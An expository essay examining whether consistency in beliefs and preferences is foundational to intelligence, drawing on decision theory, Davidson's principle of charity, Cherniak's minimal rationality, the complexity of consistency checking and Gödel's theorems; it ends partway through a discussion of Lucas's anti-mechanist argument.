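# Is consistency in beliefs and values foundational to general intelligence?

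## What does it mean to call consistency the foundation of intelligence?

An agent is anything that acts on its beliefs to get what it values, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a company or computer program. In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is consistent when its beliefs fit with one another and its values do too. People are often inconsistent, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much that matters. Some philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers hold that intelligence depends on consistency, and that an agent with contradictory beliefs or circular preferences is unstable or defeats its own ends. Others reply that every finite mind is inconsistent, often harmlessly, and that consistency is at most a by-product of competence.

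The disagreement is partly about what the words mean. "Consistency" refers to several properties, and an agent can have one without another. The meaning of "foundational" is even less precise.

### Beliefs that could all be true

A set of beliefs is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent* (2025), a study of language models (the programs behind chatbots), gives a short example of inconsistency. Suppose someone believes that A is to the left of B, that B is to the left of C, and that C is between A and B. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, so checking them one at a time or in pairs would not reveal the inconsistency.

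Consistent beliefs can still be false. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in highway traffic because its map labels the highway as the delivery spot. The map is wrong, but it need not contradict itself. Consistency guarantees only that the beliefs would all be true in some possible world, which may not be the actual one. An inconsistent set of beliefs must contain at least one falsehood, but it may contain only one, so a person with a few contradictions can easily know more than someone whose beliefs are all consistent.

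Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1, and credences are probabilistically coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For instance, a statement that must be true gets 1, and if two things cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other will happen is the sum of their credences. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain is incoherent, because exactly one of the two will happen and the credences should therefore add up to 1. Decision theorists often object to such credences with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the forecaster but together lose money whether or not it rains. Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. A credence of 0.99 in snow in Cairo next July is coherent as long as the credence in no snow is 0.01.

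### Preferences that fit together

Values are consistent when an agent's preferences do not conflict across options, descriptions and times. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea is inconsistent across options, because whichever drink she has, she would prefer one of the others. A patient who accepts an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it, but refuses it when told that 10 in 100 die, is inconsistent across descriptions.

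John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard mathematical account of value consistency in the 1940s. They considered preferences over lotteries, where a lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known chance, and they laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (and likewise for "likes at least as much as").
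- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, for that agent, as getting B for sure.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function that assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability.

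The proof constructs the numbers from the agent's preferences. It assigns 1 to the agent's best outcome, say a long holiday, and 0 to the worst, say nothing at all. If a good dinner falls somewhere in between, continuity implies that the agent finds it exactly as good as some chance of the holiday, with nothing otherwise. If that chance is 0.3, the dinner gets 0.3. Independence then allows the equivalent gamble to replace the dinner in any lottery, so a coin toss for the dinner is as good as a 0.15 chance of the holiday. Every lottery can be reduced to an overall chance of the holiday, which is its expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, so the numbers are fixed only up to the choice of zero point and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

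An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility, but it need not calculate anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to understand this result. Either utilities are basic and the agent ought to prefer whatever has higher expected utility, or preferences are basic and the utility function only summarises them. On the second reading, saying that an agent maximises expected utility means little more than saying that its preferences satisfy the axioms, so it doesn't explain why they do.

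The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also doesn't constrain beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility notes that the theorem's probabilities can be objective chances, like the odds on a fair die, whereas other theorists, such as Leonard Savage, use the agent's own credences. An agent could rank lotteries consistently and still have absurd beliefs about which lottery it was facing.

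### Is a circular preference a kind of contradiction?

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, give a reason to call both contradictory beliefs and circular preferences inconsistent. They describe an agent by the set of its attitudes (believing that it is raining, preferring sun to rain, intending to take an umbrella) and a theory of rationality by the sets of attitudes it permits. A set is consistent if an agent could hold all the attitudes in it and be rational, perhaps after adding more. It is complete if the agent could become rational by only dropping some. It is closed if it already contains every attitude that rationally follows from the ones in it.

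Decision theorists usually work with much smaller rules, each concerning two or three attitudes. Dietrich and colleagues sort these rules by form, and the same forms occur in rules for belief and rules for preference.

| Form of the rule | In beliefs | In preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: do not hold all of these | "It is raining"; "it is not raining" | A over B; B over C; C over A |
| Closedness: if you hold these, hold that | From "p" and "if p then q" to "q" | From A over B and B over C to A over C |
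| Completeness: hold at least one of these | Belief in "p"; belief in "not p" | A over B; B over A; indifference |

Their central theorem connects the two levels: an agent's attitudes as a whole are consistent exactly when they break none of the theory's consistency rules, and the same holds for closedness and completeness. They also prove that if beliefs are the only attitudes and the theory of rationality is the ordinary one, consistency in their sense is just logical consistency. Cyclic preferences are therefore inconsistent in the same sense as contradictory beliefs.

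Transitivity, which most people would name first as an example of consistent preference, is a closedness rule. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has never thought about A and C, breaks transitivity even though none of her preferences clash. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which include transitivity, therefore require much more than the absence of clashes, and an argument against clashes is not enough to justify them.

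The correspondence is also purely formal. Dietrich and colleagues take a theory of rationality as given and decline to argue that any of their sample rules is a real requirement. There is an independent reason to object to contradictory beliefs, because at least one of them must be false. Preferences are not true or false in that way, so the objection to cyclic preferences must be different. The usual candidate is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with and nothing in return.

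Following the philosopher John Broome, they also model reasoning as a conscious process that forms new attitudes from old ones and never removes any. Reasoning can therefore make attitudes closed, but it can never make inconsistent attitudes consistent. They call this result mathematically trivial and philosophically disturbing. People do lose contradictory beliefs, but on Broome's account this happens automatically rather than through reasoning, for instance when a belief fades after they notice that it conflicts with another. A broader notion of reasoning, on which a convincing argument can also remove beliefs, would avoid the result. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that thinks more must contradict itself less.

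### Conflict and incomparability

Competing values are easy to mistake for inconsistent ones. A doctor wants to spend time with her children and to finish her research, and each hour she spends on one is an hour she can't spend on the other. If she trades them off in a steady way, her preferences can satisfy all four axioms, even though she doesn't have enough time for everything she wants.

Wanting a thing and also wanting its opposite is a harder case. One of the sample rules in *Abstract rationality* forbids it, and a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to have one seems to break that rule. Whether she does depends on what a desire is. Her desires conflict if each is a final judgement about what to do. But if a desire is only an attraction to something good about an option, she can have both without inconsistency, just as a house can be both too small and well located.

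An agent may also have values that it cannot compare. Suppose someone has job offers in Oslo and Lisbon and prefers neither. The Oslo employer adds 100 euros a year, and she still has no preference. If she had been exactly indifferent before, the extra money would have made her prefer Oslo. Decision theorists say that she has a preferential gap between the two offers. The gap violates completeness, but her preferences need not conflict, because she can prefer the better-paid Oslo job to the worse-paid one and still avoid cycles. Dietrich and colleagues' framework allows such gaps, since its completeness condition can be empty, and they regard completeness as much more controversial than consistency or closedness. Decision theorists disagree about whether these gaps put an agent at a disadvantage.

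### A definition of intelligence without consistency in it

A definition of intelligence that already included consistency would settle the question by fiat. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offer one that does not. They collected definitions by psychologists and found the same elements recurring: an individual dealing with surroundings, some idea of success, and the need to adapt to situations that nobody could fully foresee. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their mathematical version is

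$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, defined only as a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a right answer. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and they consider only environments in which the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one for 1/2,048. The sum runs over E, the set of all such environments that a computer could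 in principle simulate. The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, IBM's computer that played chess superbly and did nothing else, gets a very low score because chess is only one of infinitely many environments and has a small weight. A crude learner described by Legg and Hutter scores higher. It keeps a table of which action brought the best reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time, and acts at random the other 10%.

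No term in the formula stands for consistency. Legg and Hutter write that their definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", so an agent may hold contradictory beliefs, or none, and only its results count. But consistency enters in two other ways. First, the agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical construction of Hutter's that weighs every environment by its probability given the history so far and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI has coherent beliefs and consistent values, so consistency is part of the ideal even though it is not in the definition. However, AIXI is impossible to compute, and its existence does not settle whether real agents become more consistent as they improve. Second, every environment scores the agent on a single numerical scale, so the goals are consistent before the agent does anything. The formula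 therefore measures how well an agent serves consistent goals, and does not define success for an agent whose own goals are circular.

The weights are open to dispute too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) keeps the idea of performance across many environments but rejects the extra weight for simple ones. That objection doesn't affect the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to reach goals in many different environments. This definition is enough for asking what consistency contributes.

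*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses "coherence" to mean balance between abilities such as memory, planning and abstraction, rather than consistency among beliefs. A system with no contradictory beliefs could therefore still score badly. The language model GPT-5 scored 58% when its abilities were simply averaged, and 24% after a correction for its uneven profile.

### Four claims under one word

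People who call consistency foundational to intelligence may have any of four claims in mind.

The constitutive claim is that a system must be consistent, or at least not thoroughly inconsistent, to be a mind. *The Recursive Coherence Principle* (2025) makes a bold version of this claim, that systems that lose coherence "cease to be intelligent in any functional sense". It uses "coherence" to mean that meaning is preserved from one step of reasoning to the next, which requires more than the absence of contradiction. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, under which a system that kept reaching its goals in many environments would be intelligent even if it had lost coherence.

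The claim that consistency is necessary is more modest. It accepts that inconsistent minds exist but holds that inconsistency limits what they can do. Levine gives the standard example of an agent with circular preferences, which pays to trade from one option to the next until it is back where it started, but poorer. A small inconsistency might limit a mind only slightly, but one that didn't limit it at all would be a counterexample to the strict form of the claim.

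The convergent claim is a prediction that agents become more consistent as they become more intelligent. Levine suggests that competition may drive this by selecting for agents that look like maximisers, because others can exploit the ones that don't. His "may" matters because the mechanism needs competitors who can find the inconsistency and profit from it.

The generative claim is that consistency produces intelligence. Freeman argues in *From Computation to Coherence* that genuine intelligence lies in the ability to revise one's commitments and keep reasoning when faced with contradiction. *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* offers a practical version, proposing that language models be trained on how their answers relate to one another instead of on each answer separately. The expected benefits are less flattery, fewer factual errors, and new abilities, such as models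 reliably explaining their own behaviour.

These claims need different evidence. If capable agents turn out to be consistent, that supports the convergent claim, but it doesn't show that consistency made them capable. The generative claim needs cases in which making an agent more consistent also makes it better at other things. Even then, consistency alone can't be enough for intelligence. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and an agent with no beliefs never contradicts itself, but neither would have any reason to guess one head rather than two in the coin game.

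## Can there be a mind without some minimum of consistency?

The constitutive claim, that a system must be at least partly consistent to be a mind at all, owes most to the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003). He started from the way we ordinarily work out what other people believe from what they say and do. He concluded that a creature whose beliefs contradicted one another everywhere would have no beliefs at all.

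### Davidson's argument

Imagine a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist can take the word to mean "rabbit" only if she assumes that the speaker believes he has seen one, but she can't ask him what he believes until she knows what his words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The linguist assumes that the speaker is largely rational and that his beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, and she corrects individual guesses as the evidence comes in. Davidson thought that we need this assumption to interpret anyone, even a neighbour who speaks our own language.

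Charity has two parts. One is that a speaker's beliefs mostly match the world around him, and the other is that they fit together. Only the second concerns consistency. The argument for it goes like this:

1. People ascribe beliefs and desires to make sense of behaviour. If you know that a friend intends to meet you for lunch at noon tomorrow, you can predict where her body will be, which you could never do from physics.
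2. No belief comes alone. Someone who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and that the desk is larger than the drawer. Without beliefs like these, her belief would not be about a gun or a drawer.
3. Contradictions weaken these links. Someone who thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella. If she also thinks it is not raining, neither taking the umbrella nor leaving it reveals what she believes.
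4. If contradictions were everywhere, no behaviour would be evidence for one belief rather than another, and no state would have the links that give a belief its content. The creature would have no beliefs.

The argument is weakest where it moves from requiring some coherence to requiring a lot. A person could know all about guns and drawers and still contradict herself constantly about politics. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, defends Davidson's conclusion but concedes that the need for a network of beliefs doesn't rule out many inconsistent ones. To close the gap, he asks us to imagine making a creature's attitudes more and more incoherent, and argues that we become less and less sure we are imagining an agent at all. He accepts that "agent" is a vague word with no exact cut-off, so this thought experiment supports only a gradual fading of agency.

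Some psychologists have argued that experiments on reasoning show that people are irrational. In one experiment, subjects see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other. Many turn over E and 5. The right answer is E and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 5 could. Ludwig replies that the experimenter can recognise this as a mistake only by assuming that the subjects are largely reasonable, for instance that they understood the task and were trying to do it. Davidson therefore called irrationality a "perturbation of reason". This is a good reply, but it shows that the thesis requires little, since people can fail a simple logic test and still count as largely rational.

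### The divided mind

Only something that has reasons can be irrational, so a stone can't be. This is why Davidson (2004) calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason" in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, first published in 1982. But if beliefs make sense only in the light of one another, it is puzzling how anyone could hold a belief that conflicts with the rest.

Davidson's answer starts with a man who grows a beautiful flower because he wants his neighbour to come into his garden. When she sees the flower, she wants a closer look. His desire has caused hers, but it isn't her reason for wanting to look. Davidson suggested that the same thing can happen inside one person if the mind has parts, each of which can make sense by itself. A wish in one part might cause a belief in another without being a reason for it. For example, someone who wants to be healthy might come to think that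 their chest pains are nothing serious.

O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, finds three conditions in Davidson's essays for ascribing contradictory beliefs to someone. Most of the person's beliefs must be free of contradiction. Something, even just divided attention, must keep her from being aware of both contradictory beliefs at once. And she must be able to give one up once she notices the contradiction. O'Brien's example is a physics student who calculates that a motorcycle can't take a certain corner at a certain speed, and then rides home around that corner at that speed. He seems to believe both that the bike will make it and that it won't, but he attends to only one belief at a time. The philosopher Alfred Mele disputes cases like this and thinks simpler explanations, without contradictory beliefs, usually fit the evidence better.

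Some kinds of irrationality don't require a divided mind. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses the philosopher John Heil's objection that someone who insults another person while thinking he shouldn't may simply have a desire that is stronger than he thinks its importance warrants. That seems right for weakness of will, where people act against their own better judgement, but it doesn't explain how a person can believe two contradictory things.

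### Cherniak's minimum

Davidson wrote of finding "a large degree" of consistency in other people, but he sometimes seemed to require complete consistency. He doubted, for example, that anything could convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, thinks this is false, because inconsistent preferences are often the best explanation of what people say and do. If Davidson were right, nobody could have circular preferences, so nobody could be exploited by a money pump.

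Cherniak proposes the weaker condition that an agent with beliefs and desires would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose among its beliefs. The condition covers both open inconsistencies and hidden ones, such as believing that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that the dam will not break.

He argues for this by ruling out the alternatives. The first is that there is no condition, so an agent could have any number of contradictions and never remove one. Knowing its beliefs would then not help us predict its behaviour, because for any belief it might also have the opposite and act on that instead.

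Cherniak gives three reasons for rejecting the stricter requirement that an agent remove every inconsistency. First, we don't apply this standard, since nobody concludes from one contradiction that a person has no beliefs. Second, if we did apply it, we would have to stop explaining human behaviour by beliefs, because only a creature that found much of mathematics trivial could meet it. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it does follow from the axioms of arithmetic, then anyone who accepts the axioms and denies the conjecture is inconsistent, though nobody could yet show her why. Third, it would be irrational for a human even to try to meet the standard, because checking beliefs against one another takes time and memory needed for other things.

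The philosopher Daniel Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a minimum if perfect consistency isn't required. Cherniak answers that the creature's psychology can. Someone who is thinking both that the landlord will be angry if she plays the trumpet and that she is playing it should conclude that he will be angry. Being unable to do so counts heavily against her having these beliefs, but failing to do so counts much less if she has never brought the two thoughts together. How much consistency a believer needs therefore depends on how its memory works and which inferences it finds easy.

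This is still vague, and O'Brien asks whether removing one contradiction out of a great many would be enough. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek tries to draw a sharper line by ruling out only blatant inconsistencies, such as believing something and also believing its negation. Someone like Joe is inconsistent in a less blatant way, because he hasn't connected his beliefs. He knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday, but his diary shows nothing for Wednesday evening, so he believes that he is free.

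A rule that prohibits blatant inconsistencies but permits Joe's must not assume that people automatically combine their beliefs. If Joe combined all of his, he would believe an outright contradiction, and there would be no distinction between hidden and blatant inconsistency. Hoek therefore treats each belief as an answer to a question and requires answers to match wherever questions overlap. Someone with one view about Alice's and Bob's ages and another about Bob's and Carmen's must have the same view of Bob's age in both. Joe has never asked the larger question that would join his three beliefs. The rule does exclude a person who believes something in one part of her mind and its negation in another, which Davidson's account of the divided mind allows. But the rule separates minimally rational agents from irrational ones, and an irrational agent can still have a mind.

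### Seeing the contradiction

People often hold contradictory attitudes without realizing it, but rarely do so knowingly. In *What is (In)coherence?*, Worsnip uses this difference to define incoherence. Attitudes are jointly incoherent if it is part of what they are that anyone who holds them together is disposed, under full transparency, to give up at least one. Full transparency means that the agent knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without self-deception or mental fragmentation (Worsnip, quoted in Fullhart and Martinez, *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, 2023).

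If someone reminded Joe of the party and of Sarah's birthday while he was looking at his diary, he would stop believing he was free on Wednesday. If a man attended to both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" and felt no pressure to drop either, we would doubt he believed both, and might suspect he was only repeating words. The disposition need not work through reasoning, so Worsnip's account is compatible with Broome's view that reasoning never removes a belief.

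The same test applies to preferences. On this account, circular preferences are incoherent only if having preferences at all involves being disposed to break the circle once one sees all of it.

Fink (2022), in *What (in)coherence is not*, objects that Worsnip's account cannot assess every combination of attitudes, and that it counts an agent as incoherent merely for holding a single attitude. If he is right, Worsnip needs a different definition. Believing something could still involve some readiness to drop it, or whatever conflicts with it, when the conflict is plain. This is a weak requirement. A person could have that disposition and still keep her contradictions for life because she never noticed them, just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even if it never touches water.

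### Is there a fixed threshold?

The philosopher Stephen Stich attacked the idea of a fixed minimum in 1990. According to Ludwig, Stich's target was a "fixed bridgehead", a set of inferences and beliefs that all thinkers must share. Following Cherniak, Stich imagined people who easily make inferences that we find hard, but struggle with the ones that we make without noticing. If such people could think, no particular inference would be necessary for having a mind.

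Ludwig doubts that the story makes sense, because the complicated inferences use the same concepts as the simple ones. Someone who couldn't infer "tigers have stripes" from "tigers and zebras have stripes" would hardly have the concept of "and". He also points out that nothing in the story makes these people massively inconsistent, which seems decisive here. Stich's case counts against a fixed list of inferences, but Cherniak never needed one. He requires a believer to make some useful inferences and remove some contradictions, but leaves open whether any particular inference is compulsory.

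### The people of Gullible

O'Brien goes further and argues that a community could be full of contradictions and still be intelligible. The citizens of his imaginary city, Gullible, regard trust as the highest virtue and believe whatever anyone tells them. This worked well until tourists began to lie to them for fun. The Gulliblians have found out for themselves that the earth is round, but they now also believe that it is flat. They say they expect no rain, yet they take their raincoats. They argue passionately that meat is murder and then enjoy steak tartare with the tourists. Each of the two contradictory beliefs shows in some of their behaviour, and they are usually aware of only one. Sometimes the beliefs alternate, and people stand around unable to decide, for example, whether it is Christmas.

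O'Brien argues that we can understand these people because we can imagine caring about trust as much as they do. An interpreter who assumed that they had no contradictory beliefs would misread them. O'Brien also denies that they must be able to recover from their contradictions. They might develop habits of suppression that protect the contradictions permanently, and even with unlimited mental powers they would have no need to remove the contradictions.

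One might object that the Gulliblians only accept what the tourists say without believing it, as someone might eat spinach on the working assumption that it is healthy. O'Brien answers that he can stipulate that they are fully committed to both claims. But this stipulation can't answer Davidson, who doubts that anyone could be fully committed to so many contradictions.

The story also relies on more consistency than it appears to. When a man takes his raincoat, we infer that he expects rain because we assume he thinks raincoats keep rain off and wants to stay dry. If tourists had also persuaded him that raincoats make people wetter, we could no longer infer this. And if a tourist announced that trust was a vice, the Gulliblians would have to believe that too, and their moral code would no longer explain their behaviour so well. O'Brien concedes that too much indecision could make interpretation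 impossible. He also doubts that he could understand people who, after taking a drug, inferred "not q" from "p" and "if p then q". Gullible shows that contradictions could be far more common than Davidson allowed, but not that they could be everywhere.

### Beliefs that no interpreter could find

Davidson argues from how people ascribe beliefs to which beliefs exist. A realist, who takes beliefs to be internal states that cause behaviour, can object that a mind might have beliefs even if no interpreter could work out what they are, just as a room has a temperature even if every thermometer in it is broken.

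Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, illustrates the disagreement with an example. Suppose a "cerebroscope" can read anyone's brain states in full detail, and one state has so far appeared exactly when people believed that rhubarb is nourishing. The device then detects that state in a woman for whom the belief would be unreasonable. Davidson would have to say that she doesn't believe it, because a brain state isn't a particular belief unless it has the right role, just as a chess piece's shape doesn't make it a rook.

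Jackman thinks the verdict depends on how strict the standard of reasonableness is. If the belief conflicts only with a remote consequence of her other beliefs, we should keep the reading, because people often hold such beliefs. If it breaks a rule that every mind obeys, we might have to reject the reading. But a theory of internal states can include such rules. The philosopher Brian Loar proposed fifteen of them. One is that a creature that believes "neither p nor q" does not believe p. Although Loar is a realist, he still requires a minimum of consistency, which he locates in the relations between states in the head.

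According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor opposed holism, the view that beliefs get their content only as parts of a larger pattern. If a belief about rain instead got its content from its own connection to rain, a creature could believe both that it was raining and that it wasn't, and both beliefs would still be about rain. Davidson's second step would then fail. Contradictions would make the creature less successful but wouldn't stop it from being a thinker. The strict constitutive claim therefore depends on a disputed theory of what gives beliefs their content.

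### How low the threshold is

Jackman uses his distinction to attack a different conclusion of Davidson's, that no strict laws connect mind and brain, but it applies here too. A standard of consistency that every mind meets can't be very demanding. Davidson's standard for having a mind excluded dogs, because he argued that only creatures with language behave in complex enough ways to support a network of beliefs. Most philosophers disagree, as Ludwig notes, and explain a dog's barking at a tree by its belief that a cat went up it. If they are right, the standard is low enough for a dog to meet.

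Cherniak distinguishes the inferences an agent must make to have beliefs at all from the much larger set that would be feasible and useful for it to make. An agent can become far more capable beyond this minimum by making more of the useful inferences, and the argument for a minimum gives no reason to think that removing contradictions is the main way to improve. An agent with little time may do better to leave a harmless contradiction alone and work on something else.

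A system that reached its goals in many environments would meet Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. An interpreter could make sense of its actions in terms of those goals and what it had detected, so on Davidson's approach it would count as largely consistent, whatever was going on inside it. An interpreter who starts from successful behaviour will find some consistency in every intelligent system, so finding it doesn't show that consistency caused the success.

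## Can a finite reasoner be fully consistent?

Cherniak's condition for being an agent allows many contradictions, partly because he thinks nobody has time to check everything they believe. A reasoner could be consistent without checking if it believed very little or was lucky, but one that picks up many beliefs from sources that are sometimes wrong needs some way of finding contradictions. There are mathematical limits on how well any finite reasoner can do this.

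### The cost of checking

The simplest test is to write out a truth table, with one row for every combination of true and false, and look for a row in which all the beliefs are true. The three beliefs about the dam (it will break if it rains, it is raining, and it will not break) involve two basic propositions, so the table has four rows.

| It is raining | The dam will break | Beliefs that are false in this row |
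|---|---|---|
| true | true | "The dam will not break" |
| true | false | "If it rains, the dam will break" |
| false | true | "It is raining"; "the dam will not break" |
| false | false | "It is raining" |

Every row makes at least one belief false, so the beliefs are inconsistent.

A truth table for n independent propositions has 2ⁿ rows. Ten propositions need 1,024 rows, which a computer can check in far less than a second, but each further proposition doubles the number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports Cherniak's example of a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs. A full check would take about 1.4 × 10⁴² steps, and an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more beliefs in the same time. Cherniak pointed out that even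 a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy would face such limits.

The encyclopedia mistakenly describes the steps as comparisons between pairs of beliefs. There are only 9,730 pairs among 140 beliefs, while 1.4 × 10⁴² is the number of rows in the truth table, 2¹⁴⁰. A person could compare all the pairs in a few days and still miss contradictions like the one about the dam.

Writing out the whole table is a crude method, and programs that skip large parts of it often succeed with thousands of propositions. But no known method is fast for every set of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that checking consistency is the same task as the satisfiability problem, which Stephen Cook proved in 1971 to be NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number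 of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, whereas 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every such power. Consistency is in NP because a computer can quickly confirm that all the beliefs are true in a given row. It is NP-complete because a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into a question about consistency. A fast general method would therefore also solve many hard problems in timetabling and route planning. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

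Showing that beliefs are *in*consistent may be harder still, because no single row of the truth table can show it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are probably logical truths with fewer than 100 basic propositions whose shortest ordinary proof is astronomically long. Anyone who denied one would have a hidden contradiction in their beliefs, and someone who denies Goldbach's conjecture may have one too.

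Many beliefs also contain "all" and "some", which are the subject of first-order logic. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no general test can decide whether a set of such beliefs is consistent, however much time the reasoner has. Checking a finite table of cases is not enough, because some sets of beliefs can all be true only if there are infinitely many things. An example is the set of beliefs that every number has a larger one, that no number is larger than itself, and that if a is larger than b and b is larger than c, then a is larger than c. A computer can still list proofs one by one, and it will eventually find a proof of a contradiction if the beliefs are inconsistent. If they are consistent, the search may go on forever, and no program can recognise every case in which it will.

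### Most beliefs have little to do with one another

These results are about the hardest cases, which a reasoner might rarely meet. Gilbert Harman had argued that belief can't be a matter of credences because updating n of them on new evidence could take 2ⁿ additions. In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) replies that such cases may be rare because most beliefs aren't directly relevant to one another. His beliefs about his corner shop bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only through his belief that the newspaper he buys there is a genuine copy of *The New York Times*. Once he has fixed his credence in that, he can ignore the rest of what he knows about the shop when he thinks about East Asian politics. A Bayesian network represents credences this way, by linking only beliefs that bear on each other directly. If the network is shaped like a tree, the time for an update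 grows only with the length of its longest path.

A simpler language also makes consistency easier to check. A computer can quickly check a set of beliefs that contains only plain facts and rules like "if it is raining and the gate is shut, the dam will break". But a detective who believes that either the butler or the cook did it needs a richer language.

Shortcuts like these rely on a structure that not every set of beliefs has, and Millgram doubts that real ones have it. He is discussing Harman's richer notion of coherence, which includes how well beliefs support and explain one another. Because this is a property of the whole set, a change that makes some beliefs fit together better can make the whole set less coherent. Plain consistency has the same problem, since replacing a belief to remove one contradiction may create another. This complicates the common view that people should treat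 full consistency as an ideal and get as close to it as they can, although looking for contradictions is often still worthwhile.

People cope by leaving most combinations unchecked. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, starts from the finding that a person can keep only about six items in mind at once, and argues that people can compare only beliefs they are thinking about together. Since nobody can compare a new belief with every subset of the old ones, a workable memory has to group beliefs by subject and search only a few groups at a time. People then tend to miss contradictions between groups, as well as useful conclusions. For example, at least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. But they thought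 of the moulds as a laboratory nuisance, and it didn't occur to them that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak regards such lapses as a consequence of having a workable memory.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Some limits would remain even for a reasoner with unlimited time. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that can do a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (his second incompleteness theorem). A formal system consists of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof.

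Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, a sentence G that is true exactly if the system cannot prove G. The argument then goes like this:

1. If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists. That would amount to proving that G is false, and the system would be inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot prove G.
2. This reasoning is simple enough for the system to carry out itself. It can therefore prove "if this system is consistent, then G".
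3. If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could put the two together and prove G. By step 1, it would then be inconsistent.

A reasoner can be consistent despite Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and someone else may be able to prove that it is. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency, but set theory can prove it. Proving that set theory is consistent requires a still stronger system, and so on. Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reassurance, because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

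### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought Gödel's work showed that minds are not machines. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), he imagines that someone claims to have built a machine that reasons exactly as Lucas does. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G it cannot prove. But Lucas can see from outside the machine that G is true. He can therefore do something the machine can't, so he is not that machine, and he could say the same about any other machine.

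The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published the main objection a year earlier, in reply to another version of the argument. Someone outside the machine can see only that G is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, Lucas would have to know that it is consistent. He might know this about a simple machine, but one that could match a human mathematician would be extremely complicated, and there is no general test for consistency. Even great logicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms from which he hoped to derive arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction.

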